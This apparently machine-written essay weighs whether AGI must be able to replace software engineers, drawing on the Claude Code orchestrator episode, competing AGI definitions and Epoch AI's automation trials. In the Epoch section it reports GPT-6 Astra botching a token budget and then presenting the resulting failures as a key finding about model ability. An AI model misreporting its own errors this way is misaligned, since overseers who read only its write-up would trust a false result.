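# Must AI Be Able to Replace Human Engineers to Count as General Intelligence? Known Engineering Problems as Evidence

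## What is in dispute when an AI builds something engineers already know how to build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, human-like cognitive ability. People disagree about how much such a system would have to do, and much of that disagreement is now about software. AI systems write working programs of kinds that engineers have been building for years. Some observers take this as a sign that AGI has arrived or is close. Others reply that the systems repeat solutions from their training data, or that writing a program is only a small part of an engineer's job. These two objections often appear together, but different evidence bears on each.

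Software features in this argument partly because AI companies have treated coding as a route to AGI. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in Y Combinator's interview *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* that the company had long bet that the path to safe AGI runs through coding. A model would first learn to write code, then to use tools, then to use computers.

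### The orchestrator of January 2026

On 3 January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google responsible for the Gemini API, wrote on X about a test of Claude Code. She had given it a description of a problem, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The problem was a distributed agent orchestrator, software that coordinates many AI agents on different machines. Google had been trying to build one since the previous year, and the people involved had considered various options without reaching agreement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the posts verbatim on a blog. The first post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026).

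The day after her post, Dogan clarified that Claude Code had built a toy version of the system, which was a useful starting point but nothing Google could put into production, as The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team...* (2026) reported. This corrected an easy misreading of the post, that an hour of machine time had matched her team's year of work. Google had built several versions over that year, each with tradeoffs, and none had clearly won. She said that a coding agent given the best surviving ideas can produce a decent toy version in about an hour. Her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no internal details, because Google allows Claude Code only for open-source projects.

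So the hour and the year measure different things. Dogan described the year as a time of validating options, which means much of it went into finding out what to build and getting people to agree on it. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied that AI "cuts through bureaucracy", because it will produce a first version while a large organisation is still undecided. That explains some of the gap without appealing to intelligence. Another engineer, Gene Sobolev, reported rebuilding a system in a couple of hours that had originally taken three years, but said this was possible only because of those three years.

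What the prompt contained matters more than how long the run took. Dogan said she was building on some existing ideas, but PPC Land also quotes a 4 January reply in which she said Claude Code had picked the right design from a very minimal description and had reached the ideal pattern "without instructions". Both statements can be true if the prompt set out the general approach and left the architecture open, but neither outlet printed the prompt, so outsiders cannot check. If Dogan could have written the same three paragraphs a year earlier, Claude Code went straight to a design that a group of specialists had needed months to settle on. Otherwise, some of the year's work was already in the prompt.

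The word "toy" is also imprecise. *Introducing Agent Executor, Google's distributed Agent Runtime* (Dogan and Bao, May 2026) describes what agents need to run for hours or days in production. The software has to keep a log and snapshots so that work can resume after an outage, and it has to confine agents to sandboxes, where bad code can do little harm. It lets only one component write to a session's shared record, because simultaneous updates could corrupt it, and when a user's connection drops, it fills in the responses the user missed. Dogan and Bao do not say that Agent Executor grew out of the system in the January posts, but a one-hour version could lack features like these and still look finished as long as nothing failed. Even Agent Executor was at an early stage, and Techzine's *Google launches open source runtime for AI agents* reports Google's warning that key parts of the design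 might still change.

### Two questions

The episode raises two questions, and much of the argument about it runs them together.

The replacement question is whether an AI system must be able to do an engineer's whole job to count as AGI. The view that it must can be called the replacement criterion. The question is mostly about which standard to set. Experiments can show whether a system meets a given standard, but not, by themselves, whether that standard is the right one.

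One question in dispute is whether success on a known problem is evidence of general ability at all. A known problem is one whose solution is published or widely used, and so is probably in the model's training data. A system might solve it by recall, reproducing or lightly adapting a solution it met in training. It could also solve it by reasoning from the requirements, in which case its answer would change correctly when they change. There is direct experimental evidence on this question.

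Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other. Someone can believe that AGI must do an engineer's whole job, and also that a rebuilt orchestrator is no evidence of AGI because the ideas behind it were already published. Someone can also consistently take the opposite view on both questions, and the policy writer Dean Ball came close to doing so that same month. In posts collected in *Claude Codes*, a roundup of reactions to Claude Code, Ball called Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, running inside the tool, "basically AGI" because anyone could now obtain custom software with quite high reliability. Ball counted building ordinary software as evidence without requiring the system to replace an engineer.

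Other people combine the answers differently. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses a strong replacement criterion, under which AGI could completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Yet he lists reasoning among the hurdles models have already been clearing, and concludes that intelligence and labour involve more than he had realised. On that view, a model's success can be real evidence of ability even if the model falls well short of AGI. The novelist Robin Sloan, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on 7 January, declared that AGI had arrived, because the key word in the phrase is "general". Language models turned out to have many purposes, whereas earlier landmark systems such as the Go program AlphaGo each had one. Because Sloan's argument rests on breadth, a reader could accept it and give no weight to any single rebuilt program.

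Confusing the two questions produces bad arguments on both sides. A common response to Dogan's post was that writing the code had never been the hard part, and that an AI will not talk a colleague into a design or get it past the legal department. If that is right, it counts against the idea that Claude Code could replace the team, but it has no bearing on whether Claude Code recalled the design or worked it out. Even if the whole design came from recall, engineers' jobs could still be at risk, because a lot of paid engineering consists of fitting known solutions to local needs. Engineers can also keep their jobs when AI writes the code. Anthropic still has engineers, although *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they no longer write the code that powers the company's products.

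### How a known solution gets into a model

The worry about recall comes from how developers train these systems. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers start out random. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This text is called the training data, and the training cutoff is the date after which developers added nothing more to it.

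Much of that text comes from the public web, where engineers publish source code, manuals, research papers, explanations of failures and answers to strangers' questions. A popular design appears there thousands of times, in several programming languages and many wordings, so it can enter the training data without anyone adding it deliberately. Training improves the model's predictions by adjusting its parameters to capture recurring patterns, rather than by storing the pages themselves. Even so, a passage that recurs often enough can come out almost word for word. Usually the output mixes many sources, which makes it harder to recognise as recall.

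An AI system that writes a distributed scheduler is clearly working on a known problem. A distributed scheduler is software that decides which of many machines runs which job and handles machine failures. Every company with a large data centre needs one, and engineers have been writing about them for decades. Google described its own scheduler, Borg, in a 2015 paper, and anyone can read the source code of Kubernetes, the open-source system that grew out of that experience.

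Dogan's orchestrator is harder to classify as a new or known problem. Software for coordinating AI agents was new in 2025, and Google's internal versions were not public. But many of the techniques involved, such as recovery from a log or a single writer for shared data, are old and well described. Google released Agent Executor's code in May 2026, so the model that Dogan used in January cannot have trained on it, though a later model may have. Google has also released Scion, which InfoQ (2026) says runs agents from several makers through adapters and can use Kubernetes underneath. Whether a request is a known problem can therefore depend on the model's training cutoff.

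### Practice and tools

After training a model to predict text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a task, an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes the choices that led to accepted answers more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can test a program automatically. PPC Land's *Why developers are obsessed with Claude Code* attributes much of AI's success at programming to this ease of verification. No one needs to supply a worked solution, so in principle a model can arrive at methods that its training text never contained.

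A model that has practised thousands of similar tasks may solve another without recalling a particular solution, but that success may not carry over to work it has not practised. Dwarkesh points out that suppliers now build practice environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel, whereas a humanlike learner would not have to rehearse every program it might use. He reports the reply that it is more efficient to train a common skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it on the job. He accepts this for browsers and command lines, but doubts that it holds for the many small skills specific to one workplace, such as telling whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) given how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. His argument is a good reason for caution about how far a skill extends, but it leaves open whether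 the model reasons when it does the kinds of tasks it has practised.

Claude Code is an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools. The surrounding program, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as text. The first draft does not have to be right, because the agent can run its tests, read the error message and try again. Cherny estimates, in The Decoder, that giving Claude a way to verify its work doubles or triples the quality of the result. Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* also emphasizes the command line, because it gives the agent access to everything else a computer can do.

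The loop can strengthen or weaken the evidence. An error message from a half-finished program may be unique to that program, and an agent that fixes the fault has done more than copy a published page, even if each repair is routine. But an agent with internet access can look up a solution published after its training cutoff, so anyone reporting such a result needs to state what the agent could access.

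### Anecdotes and benchmarks

Researchers usually compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In a typical programming benchmark, each task consists of existing code and a description of a change. Tests hidden from the model check whether its change works, and the score is the share of tasks that pass. A benchmark loses much of its value when its questions or answers, or close variants, appear in the training data, which is called contamination. Dwarkesh quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on a subtler problem, that billions of dollars go to experts who write questions and example answers aimed at the capabilities benchmarks measure.

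Dogan's trial had one prompt, one judge and no scoring rule, so it was not a benchmark. The judge already knew what a good answer looked like. That knowledge helped in assessing the output, and Dogan advised sceptics to try coding agents in a field where they are experts. But the published accounts describe no second run with changed requirements, so the trial as reported cannot separate recall from reasoning.

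*Claude Codes* reproduces Noam Brown's account of a more informative test from the same holiday. Brown, an AI researcher who spent six years of doctoral work on poker programs, had the agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs that solve the last betting round of a poker hand, a problem with known methods. Both agents needed an expert's guidance. As a check, Brown asked Claude Code for the expected result of always folding with $100 already in the pot, which has to be a loss of exactly $100. It gave a loss of $93 and said this was close. The program had not accounted for the fact that a card in one player's hand cannot also be in the opponent's. Once the programs worked, Brown asked for faster versions, and Codex produced one that ran six times as fast as Claude Code's, though still not as fast as Brown could have made it. Brown then asked for new algorithms that would solve the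 problem faster still, and neither agent found any. This did not surprise Brown, since a human expert would need months for that. The failure is evidence only about the models available that winter, and later models would have to be tested separately.

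## Must a system be able to replace an engineer to count as generally intelligent?

The replacement criterion is wrong as a necessary condition if a system could be generally intelligent and still be unable to do an engineer's job, and wrong as a sufficient condition if a system could do the job without being generally intelligent. Most people who appeal to the criterion want it as a necessary condition. They mean that an AI that can't do the job is not yet generally intelligent, whatever it scores on tests.

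### Why use a job as the test?

The idea is older than language models. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a founding researcher of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its side of a written conversation from a person's. Nilsson asked instead whether programs could do the jobs people are paid to do, and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rated the employment test as harder than two other proposed tests, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree by taking the same classes as human students.

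OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming people is a higher bar than doing their jobs acceptably. Dwarkesh's standard of 95% of knowledge-work jobs is also based on the work a system can do.

None of these usual definitions of AGI requires the ability to do any particular job, including an engineer's. Nilsson counted a fraction of jobs, the charter requires most work, and Dwarkesh's figure leaves out one job in twenty. A system that beat people at nearly all other paid work but failed at software engineering could still satisfy the charter. It is more reasonable to treat the engineer's job as a sample than as a requirement. Programming is among the things current models do best, so if they can't do the whole of an engineer's job, they probably can't do most other jobs either.

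A whole job tests things that a short task misses. An engineer who maintains a distributed scheduler makes long chains of decisions that depend on one another. Suppose a system gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never catches one. It would score 99% on a benchmark of the individual steps, but it would complete all 100 without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

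Engineers also have to keep learning on the job and retain corrections for months. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote at the start of 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Cotra thought this explained why agents had lower success rates on long, open-ended projects even as they surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks. Judgment is even harder to measure in a short test. Google's engineers spent much of their year on the orchestrator deciding what to build, and a test that puts that decision in the prompt doesn't measure the ability to make it.

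### Able to do the job, or already doing it?

A system may be able to replace an engineer without having done so, because actual replacement also requires an employer who is willing and legally allowed to use it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the Levels of AGI scale, that a definition should concern a system's potential rather than its deployment. In their view, it should be enough to demonstrate that the system can do the required tasks at the required level. They criticise the charter's definition partly because a system's work produces economic value only once somebody uses the system, which legal, ethical or social obstacles may prevent.

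Whether an AI can replace engineers depends on more than its capability. If a government banned AI from changing banking software, banks would soon be looking for engineers, even though the models would be exactly as capable as before.

That argument rules out "has taken the job" as a definition, but not "could do the job". Morris and colleagues accept that a definition based on being *capable* of substituting for labour would respect their principle, but they place that capability high on their scale. Competent AGI, the level they think best fits many existing definitions, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They match OpenAI's labour-replacement threshold to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. For each task, the comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's programming counts as competent if it matches the median programmer's,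 and a company with a Competent AGI could still have good reason to keep its better engineers.

Dwarkesh uses deployment differently, as evidence about ability. He thinks people are making an excuse when they attribute the limited use of AI in business to the slow spread of new technology. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and a bad hire is expensive. A model with a human worker's abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read a company's documents in minutes, and an employer who had tested one copy would know what the next would be like. If companies are not taking on such models in huge numbers, the most likely explanation is that the models can't do the work. The potential-versus-deployment principle doesn't rebut this argument, which doesn't depend on what AGI means.

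The strength of the inference depends on how much other factors slow adoption. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. That industry is lightly regulated and is already trying to automate its own research. This gives Dwarkesh some support, at least for software companies. But models improve fast enough that even a two-year delay matters. If companies take that long to react, the number of engineers they employ today is evidence about what models could do two years ago.

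A company might also keep engineers for a reason that has little to do with ability: it wants a person to answer for its systems, even if a model wrote all the code. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that people should understand and feel accountable for the systems they create, even where they let AI write parts they have not fully inspected. Layoffs can be misleading too. Companies lay off engineers to cut costs, or because they expect next year's models to be better, so a wave of layoffs wouldn't prove that current models can do the job. Direct measurements of performance on real work are better evidence than companies' decisions to keep or lay off engineers.

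### The intelligent person who is no engineer

A nurse who has never written a program cannot do a software engineer's job, but nobody concludes that the nurse lacks general intelligence. If AGI means the kind of intelligence that individual people have, a system does not need to be able to do an engineer's job to count as AGI.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, made a general version of this argument in a 2026 Comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's report for the university, they hold that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual human has either. They also say it does not require much physical ability, since Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They look for breadth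 across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong ability within them, and conclude that current language models have general intelligence if individual humans do.

Their evidence comes in tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the authors say leading models have reached it. Few humans reach the highest, revolutionary scientific discovery. None of the tiers requires doing a whole job, and most of the achievements in the middle tier are short tasks with clear answers, which people who favour a whole-job test distrust.

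In reply to that distrust, the *Nature* article argues that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which is more than anyone asks of an individual person. It treats speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition. This argument works well against the charter, but less well against a critic who demands less. An employer expects only ordinary reliability and ordinary learning from a junior engineer, but a model that lacked those would lack something that nearly every working adult has.

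In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs agrees with the philosopher Edward Feser that academics who announce human-level AI rely on a loose definition of intelligence. A critic who says this needs to name the ability the definition leaves out, and the ability to learn is an obvious candidate.

It is also how a defender of the replacement criterion can answer the example of the nurse, who could go back to college. Morris and colleagues quote a definition from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, under which AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". They also require a system to be able to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help. The criterion is harder to dismiss if it concerns what a system can learn. The nurse can't do the engineer's job because they haven't studied for it, but a current model has been trained on far more text about software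 than any engineer has read. If it still can't do the job, something other than study is missing. That could be as minor as access to the company's files or as serious as an inability to learn from its own mistakes.

Even in this form, the criterion can't require engineering ability. Many generally intelligent adults would never become competent software engineers, however much training they had. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a better criterion: an AGI should be able to do most jobs that are fully remote, need only email or text, and could be taught to any average person. The commenter explained, "Because if it really was generally intelligent why can't it do that job?"

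This is the most defensible version of the replacement criterion. It does not penalise a system for lacking a body, or for failing at work that many people couldn't learn. It would also leave out much of software engineering. No one person could do most remote jobs, but an average person could learn any one of them, so a fair test could give each copy of a model a single job to learn.

The test would work best if the developers did not know in advance which jobs it would include. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge can design any experience and does not reveal it beforehand to the AI or its human competitor. A judge could pick an occupation for which nobody had built practice tasks. This would keep the main advantage of using a job as a test, which is that the AI has to learn, without singling out software.

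Another answer to the nurse example is that the level of skill doesn't matter at all. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas explains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On this view, failing at an engineer's job shows at most that a system's level of intelligence is low.

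Morris and colleagues reply that generality has to come with performance. They argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably correctly, is not yet general enough, and they classify Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of general intelligence as Emerging AGI, the lowest level of AI on their scale. The reply is persuasive for practical purposes, because if any attempt at a task counted, however bad, a system could qualify as general without doing anything well. But the two sides mostly agree on what the 2023 models could do, and disagree about how well a system must perform to be called generally intelligent.

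The post *AGI is Here* falls somewhere between them. Its author asked what AGI would have meant in 2018 and listed four abilities: to think, to plan, to achieve goals, and to attempt most human tasks in a meaningful way. The author judged that two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, met this standard well enough to count as "minimum viable AGI", and said they could be given coding work beyond what one would expect of a junior engineer. A commenter replied that the author was using the models mostly for coding, which suited them best, and that their competence dropped steeply in other areas. If so, the comparison with a junior engineer was weak evidence of generality, even if it was accurate about programming.

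### Tools that displace a job without being intelligent

Automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators, and no one considered the exchanges intelligent. Software engineers can lose their jobs in the same way. A company with a team that runs its own scheduler can switch to a cloud provider's service and disband the team. Or it can combine a code generator, an automatic test system, a monitor that restarts failed machines and a form that staff use to request changes. Each tool is narrow, but together they may leave the engineer with nothing to do.

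Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did, so measuring an AI against human abilities may tell you little about how useful it will be. In the scheduler example, the tools succeed partly because the company has rearranged the work to suit them. If a new law required some jobs to run only on machines in certain countries, the engineer could work out what had to change, while the tools would keep working as before until someone altered them.

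So the loss of a job is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. The evidence would be much stronger if a system took over the job in its original form and kept doing it for years, because a real job keeps producing situations that nobody planned for, but the system would still have mastered only one job. Nilsson saw this problem in 2005 and argued for a single system that people could educate and that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each occupation. Nilsson's version of the employment test is much closer to a sufficient condition for general intelligence than the charter's definition is, because a collection of separate tools could not pass it.

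The answer also depends on what counts as the system. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example. Days after releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The society warns that abilities demonstrated across several AI systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

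With agents, the boundary is harder to draw, since a model can use other programs to compensate for its weaknesses. One commenter on *AGI is Here* said that the model felt like AGI only when combined with its harness. That seems reasonable, as human engineers use tools too. Another commenter, who was struggling to get a model to extract and reformat sections of books, suspected the author of mistaking a model guided by a patient human for an AGI. If an engineer supplies the judgment and corrects the errors, the pair's success doesn't show that the model could do the job alone.

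### Definitions that leave jobs out

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental abilities, without reference to jobs. An AI qualifies if its abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this using categories adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The score has ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI.

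By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The authors expected no system to reach 100% within a year. Their scores no longer describe the best models, but people now commonly describe AI's abilities as uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

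Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Their definition of AGI excludes physical work, which Replacement AI includes. They say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. They also do not equate intelligence with economic value, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

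An AI could therefore score 100% on their test and still be unable to do an engineer's job, since the test leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, points out that the test also excludes autonomous agency and does not specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Engineers are expected to act without being prompted. Still, the profile covers long-term memory storage, which is one of the things that make a whole job a good test. A system without it would have to relearn how the company works every day.

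The total can hide that kind of weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 90% overall but be badly impaired because it scored zero for memory storage, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the averaging instead. Its formula raises each of the ten scores to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. Lower values of *p* give weak areas more influence. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), and a single zero brings the total to zero.

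The score depends heavily on the choice of *p*. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage instead of none, its ordinary average (*p* = 1) would have risen only from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean (*p* = 0) would have risen from 0 to about 49%. The paper plots scores over a range of exponents and measures the area under the curve, so that no single exponent decides the result. Low exponents are probably closer to how an employer would judge the system, since writing excellent code does not make up for forgetting every instruction.

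Researchers also disagree about whether a workaround counts as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of very long prompts in place of real long-term memory a "capability contortion", which hides the weakness and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said it matters whether the system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and treated it as a detail whether memory sits in the model's parameters or in a scratchpad where the model writes notes. Brockman added that notes had gone further than seemed reasonable. For the replacement question, Brockman is right that an employer has no reason to care where the memory is kept. Testing would show whether notes are good enough for months of engineering.

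Google DeepMind has adopted an approach similar to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the earlier levels, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

Joscha Bach, who like Nilsson wants a system that learns, also asks for efficiency, which neither a job nor a profile of abilities would test. In Musser's article, Bach says that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet, or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. It should be more compact than a human being, and learn and reason better after reading far less. François Chollet's account of intelligence also centres on efficient learning. By Bach's standard, a model could do the work of every engineer and still not qualify if it had needed too much data to learn how.

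Morris and colleagues would object that a definition of intelligence should concern what a system can do, and that this one concerns how the system comes to succeed. The objection is a good one if the purpose is to predict AI's effect on the economy, because the amount of training data is irrelevant to that. But Bach's question is more useful than a list of the jobs a system can already do if the purpose is to know how the system will handle work that has left little written record.

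### Dean Ball, Ajeya Cotra and a clearer milestone

Ball remarked that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI and suggested that it at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra was among those who disagreed, arguing that the model could not yet do some useful cognitive things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. This counterexample is a little weak. OpenAI's charter requires "most" valuable work, so one failure can't refute the claim by itself, and many intelligent people would lose money on a vending machine. The failure is stronger evidence of the trouble with long projects that Cotra describes.

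Cotra saw little value in arguing over the word and tried to avoid using it. Cotra proposed instead "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thought this might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

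The milestone is clearer than "most cognitive tasks", and people who agree that AGI is already here may disagree sharply about when the milestone will be reached. It also depends on deployment, which Morris and colleagues wanted to keep out of the definition. An AI might be able to run a power station but have no robots to do it with. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage in a forecasting target, because she expects companies to rush to automate their own production once AI can handle it, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

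The milestone is far too demanding to answer the engineer question, though, because no person, and probably no company, could keep the world's chip industry going alone. Cotra chose it to think about whether AI could take over the world, and says that different purposes call for different milestones. An employer deciding whether to hire needs a much lower one.

Some commenters on *AGI is Here* also wanted to give up the yes-or-no question. One borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to friends hiking up a mountain into cloud. There is no exact point at which they enter it, and what matters is whether they can still see well enough to go on without a rope. Another commenter insisted on a strict definition, under which an AI is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical human can do and it can't. That rule is testable, but it would let one odd failure outweigh any number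 of successes.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the Stratechery interview, he said that the model that crossed "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not worked out that way.

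Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Huang had an obvious commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year.

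The AGI Society reviewed both claims on 10 September and found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed, including Nilsson's employment test. Astra had strong results on several, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but nobody had directly evaluated it on some other abilities proposed as part of general intelligence. The society also noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. This makes the lack of a definition more serious, because readers can't rely on a standard one instead.

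In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted that people would discover trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Such failures would count against a claim that Astra matches every human ability, but on the view argued in *Nature*, they would not show that it lacked general intelligence. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made the more basic objection that, without a stable definition of AGI, there is nothing to judge OpenAI's claim against. She also asked why economic value should set the threshold, since what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

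The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint about Marcus, who co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but relied against Huang on ten tasks from a bet. Some of those tasks look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. The criticism is fair if Marcus means the ten tasks as a minimum. But Marcus and Miles Brundage, the other party to the bet, had described success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. That would make success closer to a sufficient condition, so a system that failed could still be an AGI.

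Brockman's claim, at least, did not depend on AI replacing engineers. He said in the same interview that software engineers were working harder than ever, because any time their agents spent idle was lost.

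## How far can AI systems replace engineers today?

An engineer's job is too long and varied to test as a whole, so evaluators give AI systems sample tasks from jobs and grade their work. The scores depend heavily on who picks the tasks and how strictly they grade. The most direct test of 2026 took its tasks from research staff, whose work includes some programming, and graded the models by the standard those staff have to meet.

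### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a trial of AI agents in *How close is AI to taking my job?* In February 2026, senior researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time three tasks that people at Epoch had done, mostly from his own work. The trial relied on human judgment of the output instead of automatic scoring. The agents failed all three tasks, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

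*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) expanded this into a collection called the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks are ones that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as staff do. For each task, a rubric lists what Epoch would expect of an employee's version. A model's score is the share of those items that its output meets, and at 100% Epoch would be content to automate the task. Hong and colleagues tested six models on five categories of work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

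Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that Epoch could automate 65% of the work. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Misreading the failures was a more serious mistake than setting the limit too low, because a manager who saw only the write-up would have believed a false result.

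The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a graph cluttered with too much information. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newest two. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so Epoch couldn't simply have used a model as the reviewer.

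The best average rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks, but the average is an imperfect measure of progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October report, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the average could stay level even as its staff hand more tasks to models. Epoch is also a single small organisation judging work by its own taste. An employer with lower standards might have automated more already.

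General benchmark scores would not have predicted the November result. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, yet they finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Strength in one field can also hide weakness in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. In software engineering, however, it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167, a small gap that reverses the overall ranking.

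### What a 27-hour time horizon means

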